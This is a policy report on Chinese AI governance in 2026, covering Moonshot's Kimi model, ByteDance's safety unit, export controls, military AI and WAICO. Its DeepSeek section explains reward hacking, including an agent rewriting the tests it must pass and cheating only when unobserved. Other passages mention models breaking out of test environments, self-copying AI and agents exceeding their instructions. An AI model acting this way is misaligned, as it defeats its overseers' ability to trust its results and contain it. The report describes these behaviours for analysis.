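Moonshot went further in October 2026 by giving up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Its developers found that cyber material had gotten into the training data and the environments where the model practiced tasks. They removed it from both but kept general coding skills, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This suits an open-weight model because users can remove refusals fairly easily but would have to train a missing skill back in.

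Moonshot restricted the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent, so the restricted model failed twice as often. It still did better than its predecessor, though nobody had independently verified the scores, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

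Moonshot described its aim as not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit depends on competitors, because if another company releases a model that is better at hacking than any before it, Moonshot can release open weights that match it and still meet that aim.

A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The controls were still a draft, and developers have to filter training data before or during training, so the legal motive suggested by the timing is possible only if Moonshot knew about the proposal in advance. Commercial interest is a weak explanation for the filtering, although Moonshot limited the commercial downside by keeping the coding skills.

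The best explanation for Moonshot's filtering is probably that the company was concerned about misuse and wanted to keep publishing weights without provoking a crackdown. Records of when it began filtering and when it was in contact with regulators would help separate these motives. Independent testers could also try to restore the missing skill with a little extra training. If they could do it in an afternoon, the measure would have had some downside for Moonshot while protecting very few people.

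### ByteDance creates a safety department

On October 13, 2026, Chinese media reported that ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, was creating a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. The department will work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Chinese developers had mostly handled such work as part of company-wide compliance. According to the reports, Seed is the first Chinese frontier laboratory to give it a separate department.

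ByteDance formed the new department partly by moving in its existing Responsible AI team and part of its chatbot team. It also planned to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams receive, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. For a company of ByteDance's size, the computing power would be a much bigger commitment than the ten salaries.

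Seed itself gave a commercial reason in a recruitment post described in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, calling safety and alignment fundamental abilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. A business that sells agents needs customers to trust them with passwords and money. ITHome's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* reported the news alongside recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had gone beyond their instructions, so customers had a current reason to worry.

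Western practice seems to have influenced the department's design. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's term for this work, and nuclear and biological risks are standard subjects in American safety policies. China's legal rules explain less, because they mostly concern content. Official framing probably helped, since Xi had called for measures against loss of control three months earlier, but he had not asked companies to set up departments. Commercial interest best explains the work on agents, but it is a less convincing explanation for the work on nuclear and biological risks, which few customers would ask about. The department's influence will depend on whether Yan can delay a model that Wu wants to release, which ByteDance could show by publishing the department's authority and thresholds.

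### DeepSeek and reward hacking

DeepSeek's work on *reward hacking*, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026, is the least visible of the four cases. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. The reward then reinforces the cheating.

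Reward hacking is connected to loss of control. TC260's latest framework describes an extreme case, in which models broke out of a test environment to improve their scores. But commercial interest is enough to explain DeepSeek's work on the problem, even if nobody there worries about catastrophe, because an agent that fakes its results is a bad product.

It is still just as useful for safety, up to a point. A company improving its product will remove the cheating that customers notice, but it has less reason to look for an agent that cheats only when nobody is checking, especially if looking slows training or lowers benchmark scores. Evidence that DeepSeek had accepted slower training or lower scores for this purpose, or had published its tests for self-replication and hacking, would be a much better sign that safety was guiding its decisions.

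## Why does China promote open models, and how does it weigh their risks?

Many of China's leading developers publish the weights of their strongest models, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. China's leaders encourage the practice anyway, because open models win users abroad, make up for scarce chips and free Chinese institutions from foreign suppliers. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on the most advanced models but included a wide exception for companies that publish their weights.

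### What China gains from openness

In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi called on countries to encourage "open source and openness" (开源开放). The slogan is older than open-weight models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* traces it to the 2017 AI plan, where it seems to mean sharing technology in general, but many listeners took Xi's use of it as an endorsement of open-weight models. Because Xi followed the slogan with his point about risk and control, Tech Policy Press thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that its Qwen 3.8 model would be open, although it had kept the previous version closed. It had probably decided this before Xi spoke.

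Chinese officials present open models as help for developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, is more candid about what China gets in return. He calls the models a "digital public good" whose users will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it" (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI program built a model on Qwen. It is less clear that the norms spread with the models, since a developer in Singapore can retrain Qwen and ignore Chinese standards.

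Openness also helps Chinese companies cope with the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. When a company publishes its model, outsiders can help improve it and run it on their own chips. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model if they have its weights.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to release open models. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said DeepSeek's success changed the leadership's mind. By his account, an open model made a company famous, and some of the people who tried it became paying customers. He added that Americans "just don't accept your API" if you are Chinese, meaning that they won't send their data to a model on a Chinese company's servers. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba's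 engineers and managers reportedly disagreed in January 2026 about how much to publish. The state evidently encourages openness but leaves the choice to companies.

The final argument for open weights is security. A Chinese bank, ministry or military unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. Chinese institutions therefore have a good reason to want the weights, but this is a weak argument for publishing them, because DeepSeek could give the military a private copy.

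### Did American chip controls make China more open?

Jin and colleagues looked for a link between US containment and China's open models in policy documents, model releases, research papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In their main test, they compared the number of *forks*, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, in the weeks before and after four US measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

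After these measures, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the series associated with China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks. In the American series they rose by 0.012, or about one every 83 weeks. The gap was widest around the measures that directly restricted chips, as we would expect if the controls caused it. Jin and colleagues also tracked projects unrelated to language models, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the explanation.

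They write only that containment is "associated with" greater openness. Their method of identifying countries is one reason for caution. They assigned every fork made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States, which gives China 18 hours of the day. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese series includes Europe's working day and the American morning, so the method could hide a Chinese response or mistake a European one for it. Other events may also have mattered. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 controls, which gave developers another reason to copy code for language models.

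A bigger limitation for explaining Chinese policy is that forks measure how much developers use open code, including American code, not why Chinese companies publish models. The number of Chinese open models rose quickly after 2022, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and companies everywhere began building more models. Chinese support for open source predates the chip controls, going back to the 2017 plan and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. The controls probably made this existing policy more valuable to China.

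Jin and colleagues also tested whether outsiders improve open models for free, by comparing 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that other developers had modified. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as models got larger. Chinese companies therefore get the least outside help with their largest models, where the chip shortage hurts them most.

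### The Chinese case for caution

TC260 has warned about the misuse of open models since 2025, but Chinese legal scholars have been more specific about what to do.

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026. Developers would only have to file basic models with regulators. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the state to forbid publishing any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Banning models that can find weaknesses would be very restrictive, because a model that is good at fixing software is usually good at finding its flaws.

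Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University don't think open models urgently need regulation, but they warn that a jump in the models' abilities could quickly make it urgent. According to Concordia AI, they want a permanent center to assess open models by how capable they are and how far they could spread. They also point out that China has no adequate way to track where its open models go.

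Others think that publishing models adds little danger. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough computing power, already has better models. In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster of Stanford suggests another reason for Beijing's patience. Chinese models are thought to be about six months behind American ones, so officials may expect American laboratories to encounter any new danger first, which would give China time to stop its next release.

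Both arguments have weaknesses. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Those hackers didn't need the resources of a government. Six months' warning helps only with the next model, because nobody can recall one that is already public if it turns out to be dangerous.

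The Western case against open weights centers on developers losing control of weights once they publish them, which is the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The developer of a closed model can still block a hacker's account or fix a flaw for every user at once. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the same concern about losing control at the May roundtable.

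Chinese scholars differ in also counting the developer's loss of control as a benefit. A bank in Nairobi that runs its own copy of Qwen doesn't have to fear that Washington or Alibaba will cut it off. But Alibaba also can't repair a dangerous flaw in that copy. Whether people think the benefit outweighs the risk will depend on whether they worry more about dependence on a foreign supplier or about misuse.

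Moonshot makes a different argument for openness. According to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company says open models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is a real benefit, but attackers can search the same systems for flaws, and the owners may be slow to fix them.

### The export controls of October 2026

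On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would require a license.

The prohibited group includes AI that is highly effective at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. It also covers models trained on the most sensitive classes of Chinese data, and advanced agents for the military, core government work and critical infrastructure. The restricted group includes tools for finding software vulnerabilities, AI chip designs, large computing clusters and the core technology of frontier models. A model counts as frontier if it meets any one of three tests:

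- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the first threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter test matters more because many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. Judging by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at once. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters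 were active.

These restrictions were still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let its owner come under foreign control. They must judge for themselves whether the rule applies. ChinaTalk connects the provision on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Beijing forced the companies to undo the deal.

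Under the draft, a company's obligations would depend on how a restricted model leaves China, as the Commerce Ministry explained in published answers:

| How foreigners would get the model | What the company would need |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, a website or an API | No export license |
| From weights that are already public | No export license |
| From weights the company newly publishes | An automatic license |
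| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | An automatic license |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary license |

Concordia AI concluded in *AI Safety in China* that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The exemptions and companies' later actions support that view. A social media account linked to state television wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration and the procedures for open release, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Two days later, Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, by November 4, evidently not expecting the ministry to stop it.

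Colville agrees that open releases will probably continue, but he is more concerned about the new license. The ministry says companies will be able to export as soon as they report. But China has no established procedure for automatic technology licenses, and the equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days. The ministry could also use the extra step to delay or block a release. Such delays can be effective, as in 2025, when the ministry's slow licensing of rare earths disrupted supplies around the world.

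### Safety, security or commercial advantage?

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as a main reason for the AI controls. It wants to keep dangerous tools away from "non-state actors" and keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting AI that writes malware and the mention of AI that copies itself both fit that explanation well.

Concern about risk doesn't explain China's planned export rules for frontier models well. A model could need a license because it is one of the ten most popular in the world, or even one of the ten safest. The same announcement covers solar panels and gene therapy, and a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) said that China has a growing edge in all three industries. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models, chip designs and clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on sensitive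 data and hacking mainly protect the state. Chinese officials may not see these as separate motives, since Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

Under the exemption for open release, a company needs an ordinary license to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, but can get an automatic one to publish the same weights to everybody, including that customer. A government worried mainly about misuse, or trying to keep the weights secret, would control open release more tightly than installation for a single customer. The arrangement makes more sense if Beijing wants open models to spread worldwide but doesn't want foreigners to buy exclusive control of Chinese technology, and wants to know what is leaving the country. Beijing seems to have based the general rule on commercial and strategic advantage, and the exceptions on security.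 Concern about AI escaping human control probably played only a small part.

It would be strong evidence of a change of course if the ministry refused to license an open release from DeepSeek or Moonshot, or if the final catalogue required ordinary licenses for publishing weights. Neither would prove that safety was the reason. A rule that made publication depend on tests for dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size or ranking, would be better evidence of that. Alibaba's decision to launch its latest Qwen model without releasing the weights, which Ding and Anderson reported in November, is harder to interpret, because Alibaba's large cloud business gains when customers have to use its servers, and the company had closed some of its models before there were any export controls.

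## How does China frame the military use of AI?

In diplomacy, China says that people must control weapons and that the major powers should avoid an AI arms race. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing for wars in which AI speeds up or takes over much of what commanders do. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese diplomats would ban only a very narrowly defined class of weapons and have barely defined "human control".

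### Five conditions for a ban

In April 2018 China submitted a paper to the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person. The paper listed five basic characteristics of such weapons. In 2022 China used the same five to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from "acceptable" ones.

| Condition | What it means | What falls outside it |
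| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough force to kill | A drone that only scouts or jams radios |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes at any point in the task | A weapon whose operator approves the target |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the attack once it has started | A weapon with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills whatever the conditions or the target | A weapon that looks for a particular kind of target |
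| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds what people expected | A weapon whose software stays fixed after launch |

On the usual reading, the ban covers only weapons that meet all five of China's conditions. Many people would call a drone a killer robot if it circled over a battlefield, recognized tanks and attacked them without human approval. But that drone would fail three of the conditions if its operators could recall it, it attacked only tanks and its software didn't change in flight.

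A weapon that met all five criteria would be of little use to an army. No commander wants a machine that nobody can stop and that may attack his own troops, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China also said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it didn't propose banning their development. Supporting this ban therefore requires China to give up very little.

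"Acceptable" weapons can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time and they must comply with the law of war. Some weapons fit neither category. If an enemy jams the tank-hunting drone's radio link, its operators can no longer stop it, so it isn't acceptable, but it still doesn't meet all five conditions for being unacceptable. This case matters because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack by themselves.

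The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also gives the military wide discretion. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but bans no type of weapon outright. Its main advantage is that it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. China has not published an equivalent procedure, so outsiders can't tell who in the PLA would have to approve the tank-hunting drone.

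### Support for principles, less for details

China's 2021 position paper on military AI covers far more than autonomous weapons. In it, China asks countries, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, not to seek absolute military advantage, and to guard against miscalculation and escalation. China also holds people ultimately responsible for what weapons do. The request not to seek absolute advantage is fairly clearly aimed at the United States, though it would also restrain China if the PLA ever took the lead.

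China had several chances to turn such principles into more specific commitments at the international conferences on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a short, general call to action. China attended the second, in Seoul in 2024, but unlike the United States, it did not endorse the more practical "blueprint for action". At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed the final declaration. China also abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by a large majority.

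China may have had reasons for this other than protecting its weapons programs. It prefers UN bodies, where it has more influence than at conferences organized by American allies. But it also abstained at the UN, which suggests that it objected at least partly to the content of the texts.

In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that major powers should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, according to Concordia AI. Two months later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control, which gives the position of the central government and not just its diplomats. It calls for keeping weapon systems under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications". Concordia AI notes that it also calls for quality control, plans for responding to risks, and measures against the spread of dangerous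 AI.

Quality control is probably the most useful item on that list, since a faulty targeting system can kill the wrong people even if an officer approves every attack. The white paper warns about AI and dual-use chemicals, but its section on nuclear arms does not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI cautions against reading much into this difference. The chemical passage may only advertise a workshop that China had co-hosted, and other Chinese government bodies have discussed AI's nuclear risks.

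### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

*Intelligentized warfare* (智能化战争) is the Chinese term for war in which AI is the main source of military advantage. In Chinese military thinking, it follows two earlier stages. *Mechanized* forces gain their advantage from tanks, ships and aircraft, and *informatized* forces gain theirs from the networks that connect them. Intelligentized forces would also use algorithms to interpret the networks' data and choose a response. Xi called for faster progress on military intelligentization at the 2017 Party Congress, and the government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

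Much of the expected advantage is speed. Suppose satellites and drones detect an enemy convoy. In an informatized force, staff officers compare the reports, work out what the convoy is doing and propose a plan to their commander. In an intelligentized force, software would combine the reports, suggest several plans with estimated results and pass the chosen one to unmanned weapons. If that takes two minutes instead of forty, the convoy has had little time to move. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster and gain an advantage by acting before its adversaries.

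The same reasoning makes human control harder to keep. Each human check takes time, so an army that removes it can act sooner. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, named her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* after a Chinese version of this idea, a point at which people can no longer keep up with combat between machines. An officer could still be formally in charge at that point but would not have time to override the software.

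### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese defense experts are often less confident about AI than official slogans suggest. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The articles described technical obstacles, including poor military data, networks that an enemy could attack, and AI systems that commanders can't understand well enough to trust. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, which makes the data problem worse. A model trained mainly on exercises may learn how the PLA expects an enemy to behave, which could be quite different from how the enemy does behave.

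Ryan Fedasiuk's earlier CSET study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), also drew on Chinese-language articles. It found recurring concerns about *strategic stability*, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first. AI could undermine this stability by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles, or by giving leaders false information during a crisis.

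Journal articles are not doctrine, and both studies predate the strongest current models. The people writing the articles also have mixed incentives. An engineer who writes that military data are poor may be asking for money to improve them, and an officer who thinks the whole program is a mistake would probably not publish that. The articles are still good evidence that Chinese specialists know about these problems, because many of the specialists were writing for colleagues.

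Civilian experts share the concern about escalation. Li Yan, who studies technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, warned in late 2025 that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other and, without good ways to manage a crisis, into an uncontrollable confrontation. In the same interview she accused the United States of having included "cognitive warfare", the manipulation of what people believe, in its military planning since 2015. American officials make similar accusations against China.

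American military experts share most of these concerns, including brittle software, hacked networks and officers who accept whatever a screen recommends. Liao fears that commanders on either side will come to rely on machines under wartime pressure unless governments specify which decisions people must make. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also says that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

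### The Party's additional problem

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the state. In most units a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Party committee makes the major decisions. Autonomous weapons raise a problem for this system that the American military doesn't have in the same form. A committee can't deliberate about an attack that software plans and launches in seconds, and commissars, who are trained to judge whether officers are loyal, can't assess a model the same way.

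Sheehan and Singer's point that a loss of human control would also be a loss of Party control applies especially well to the military. American officers also insist on a chain of command that ends with an elected president, but China's military has a second chain, of political officers, to preserve.

AI could also strengthen the Party's control. Chinese military media have complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. Software that recommends decisions could compensate for weak officers, and better networks would let leaders in Beijing watch and direct distant units. The Party therefore has reasons to both want and distrust AI in command posts. It would probably be most comfortable with systems that report upward and wait for approval, but waiting would sacrifice some of the speed that intelligentized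 warfare is supposed to provide.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from the White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. It was the first time the two countries had addressed AI and nuclear weapons together in this way. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva that May, had apparently not touched on nuclear decisions.

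The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used almost the same words in its 2021 position paper, so Beijing wasn't agreeing to anything new. Agreeing that a person should decide on nuclear war was more of a concession, though it didn't affect the number of warheads. Washington had been trying for months to get China to discuss nuclear arms, and an earlier round of official talks had stalled. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, and China has generally resisted talks that could limit this growth.

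The understanding reached in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information on which a leader bases it. If an AI system that monitors satellites wrongly reported that missiles were heading for Beijing, and a leader with minutes to respond believed the report and ordered a launch, neither side would have broken the understanding, because a person made the decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further than the Lima understanding, committing the United States to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

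This gap matters particularly to China because its official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so a Chinese leader would have to know whether an attack had really begun. The Pentagon expects China to keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, which would leave less time to check a warning. A useful next step would be for each country to explain how people check its warning systems, but when the leaders met, it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

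### Trump and Xi on military decisions

Two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a much broader understanding. On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told the American television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described this in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

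- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI is the administration's term for AI
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version applies to every military decision an AI system makes, the second only to major actions, and the third only to launching a major operation. Warships of both navies carry automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react. The first version might forbid using those guns in automatic mode, depending on whether switching them on counts as involvement. The third would allow it, and would also let AI choose every target once a person had started the operation.

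In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, not as something both leaders accepted, and uses the word "agreed" only for drawing up an action plan for stable relations.

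| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026: Bessent | Shenzhen, 2026: Xinhua |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where it appears | White House statement, echoed in the Chinese summary | Television interview | Official Chinese summary |
| What people should control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or at least major operations | AI in general |
| Status | Both leaders affirmed it | Both leaders agreed to it | Xi called for it |
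| Meaning of human control | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Means of checking | None | None announced | None |

No American document settled the difference. The United States had not published its own account by November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and VOA later reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

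Xi may have said something about military AI that the Chinese summary left out. Official summaries do omit things. The summary of his January 2026 speech to the Politburo, for example, left out "technology out of control". He could easily have accepted the position, since the arms control white paper already called for human control of weapons. But Bessent could also have reported a general remark as a military commitment. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes Xi using nearly the same wording about AI as a whole at the White House in September, so the wording in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new agreement on weapons.

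The safest conclusion is that both leaders endorsed human control in principle. The military details come only from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee the armed forces. A matching statement from China's defense ministry would make his account much more credible.

### What human involvement would have to mean

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Signing an agreement that matched Bessent's account would not settle either question. If a system proposed 600 targets in an hour to one officer who had to approve each of them, he would have six seconds per target. A person would be involved in every decision, but he could do little more than trust the machine. A rule that set a minimum time for review, or required the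 officer to look at evidence the AI had not selected, would protect people better than one that only required a person to be "involved".

Checking compliance would be harder still. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software setting that its operators can change in seconds. To verify it, each country would have to show the other its code or its records of past operations, which would also reveal how to defeat the weapon. Neither government has suggested this.

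China and the United States could start with less secret matters, such as telling each other what they mean by a major military action or which nuclear tasks they will never give to AI. They could also agree on how to report a malfunction that the other side might mistake for an attack, perhaps through the AI safety channel that CBS News reported in September. These steps would give each side something specific to hold the other to, though they would not prove that a person controlled a particular weapon.

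## What does China want from global AI governance?

In talks between governments on AI, China generally asks for a central role for the United Nations, an equal right for every country to develop the technology, help for poorer countries, and no blocs that shut others out. Since July 2026 it has also been able to pursue these aims through an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Preventing an AI catastrophe is only a small part of this program, which is surprising given how much China's standards committee now writes about loss of control.

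### From Bletchley to Shanghai

In November 2023 China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Its delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, said at the summit that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI. The summit's practical results involved fewer parties. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits* lists the British and American safety institutes and promises by companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to let governments test models before release.

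After that, China was selective about which summit statements it signed. It took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but didn't sign the ministers' statement, which committed governments to work on thresholds for severe risks. It did sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which dealt mostly with inclusion and sustainability. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement.

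The UN has suited China better. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the resolution connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. It passed by consensus, without a vote, and the United States co-sponsored it. This support shows that the goal was easy to accept, but it is little evidence of how many countries wanted China to lead. China and Zambia now chair a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, which includes about eighty countries and UN entities.

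Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover AI safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Li also warned against a monopoly over AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

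### WAICO's members and powers

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on July 16, 2026. Eight countries followed the original 29 within weeks, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which gives the membership in early August:

| Region | Signed on July 16 | Joined soon afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia, including Russia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
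| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls all the original signatories countries of the Global South, a label that doesn't fit Russia, Belarus or Serbia very well. A Chinese official told the paper's author privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

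The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN agency. Any state may join. A Council of members makes decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups.

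A treaty usually doesn't bind a state that has signed it until the state also ratifies or accepts it. On November 9, China's Foreign Ministry said that China had been the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives November 26 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two.

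SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is training, technology and research for developing countries. The second is a "supply-demand matching platform" to connect countries that want AI with those that can provide it. The third is support for the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The guidelines that Ma said would come first are not on the list. But RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards as one of WAICO's main functions.

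WAICO's stated aims include mitigating risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, so its Council could address frontier risk by creating a working group on dangerous capabilities or helping members learn to test the models they import. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), says in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behavior than comparable Western ones.

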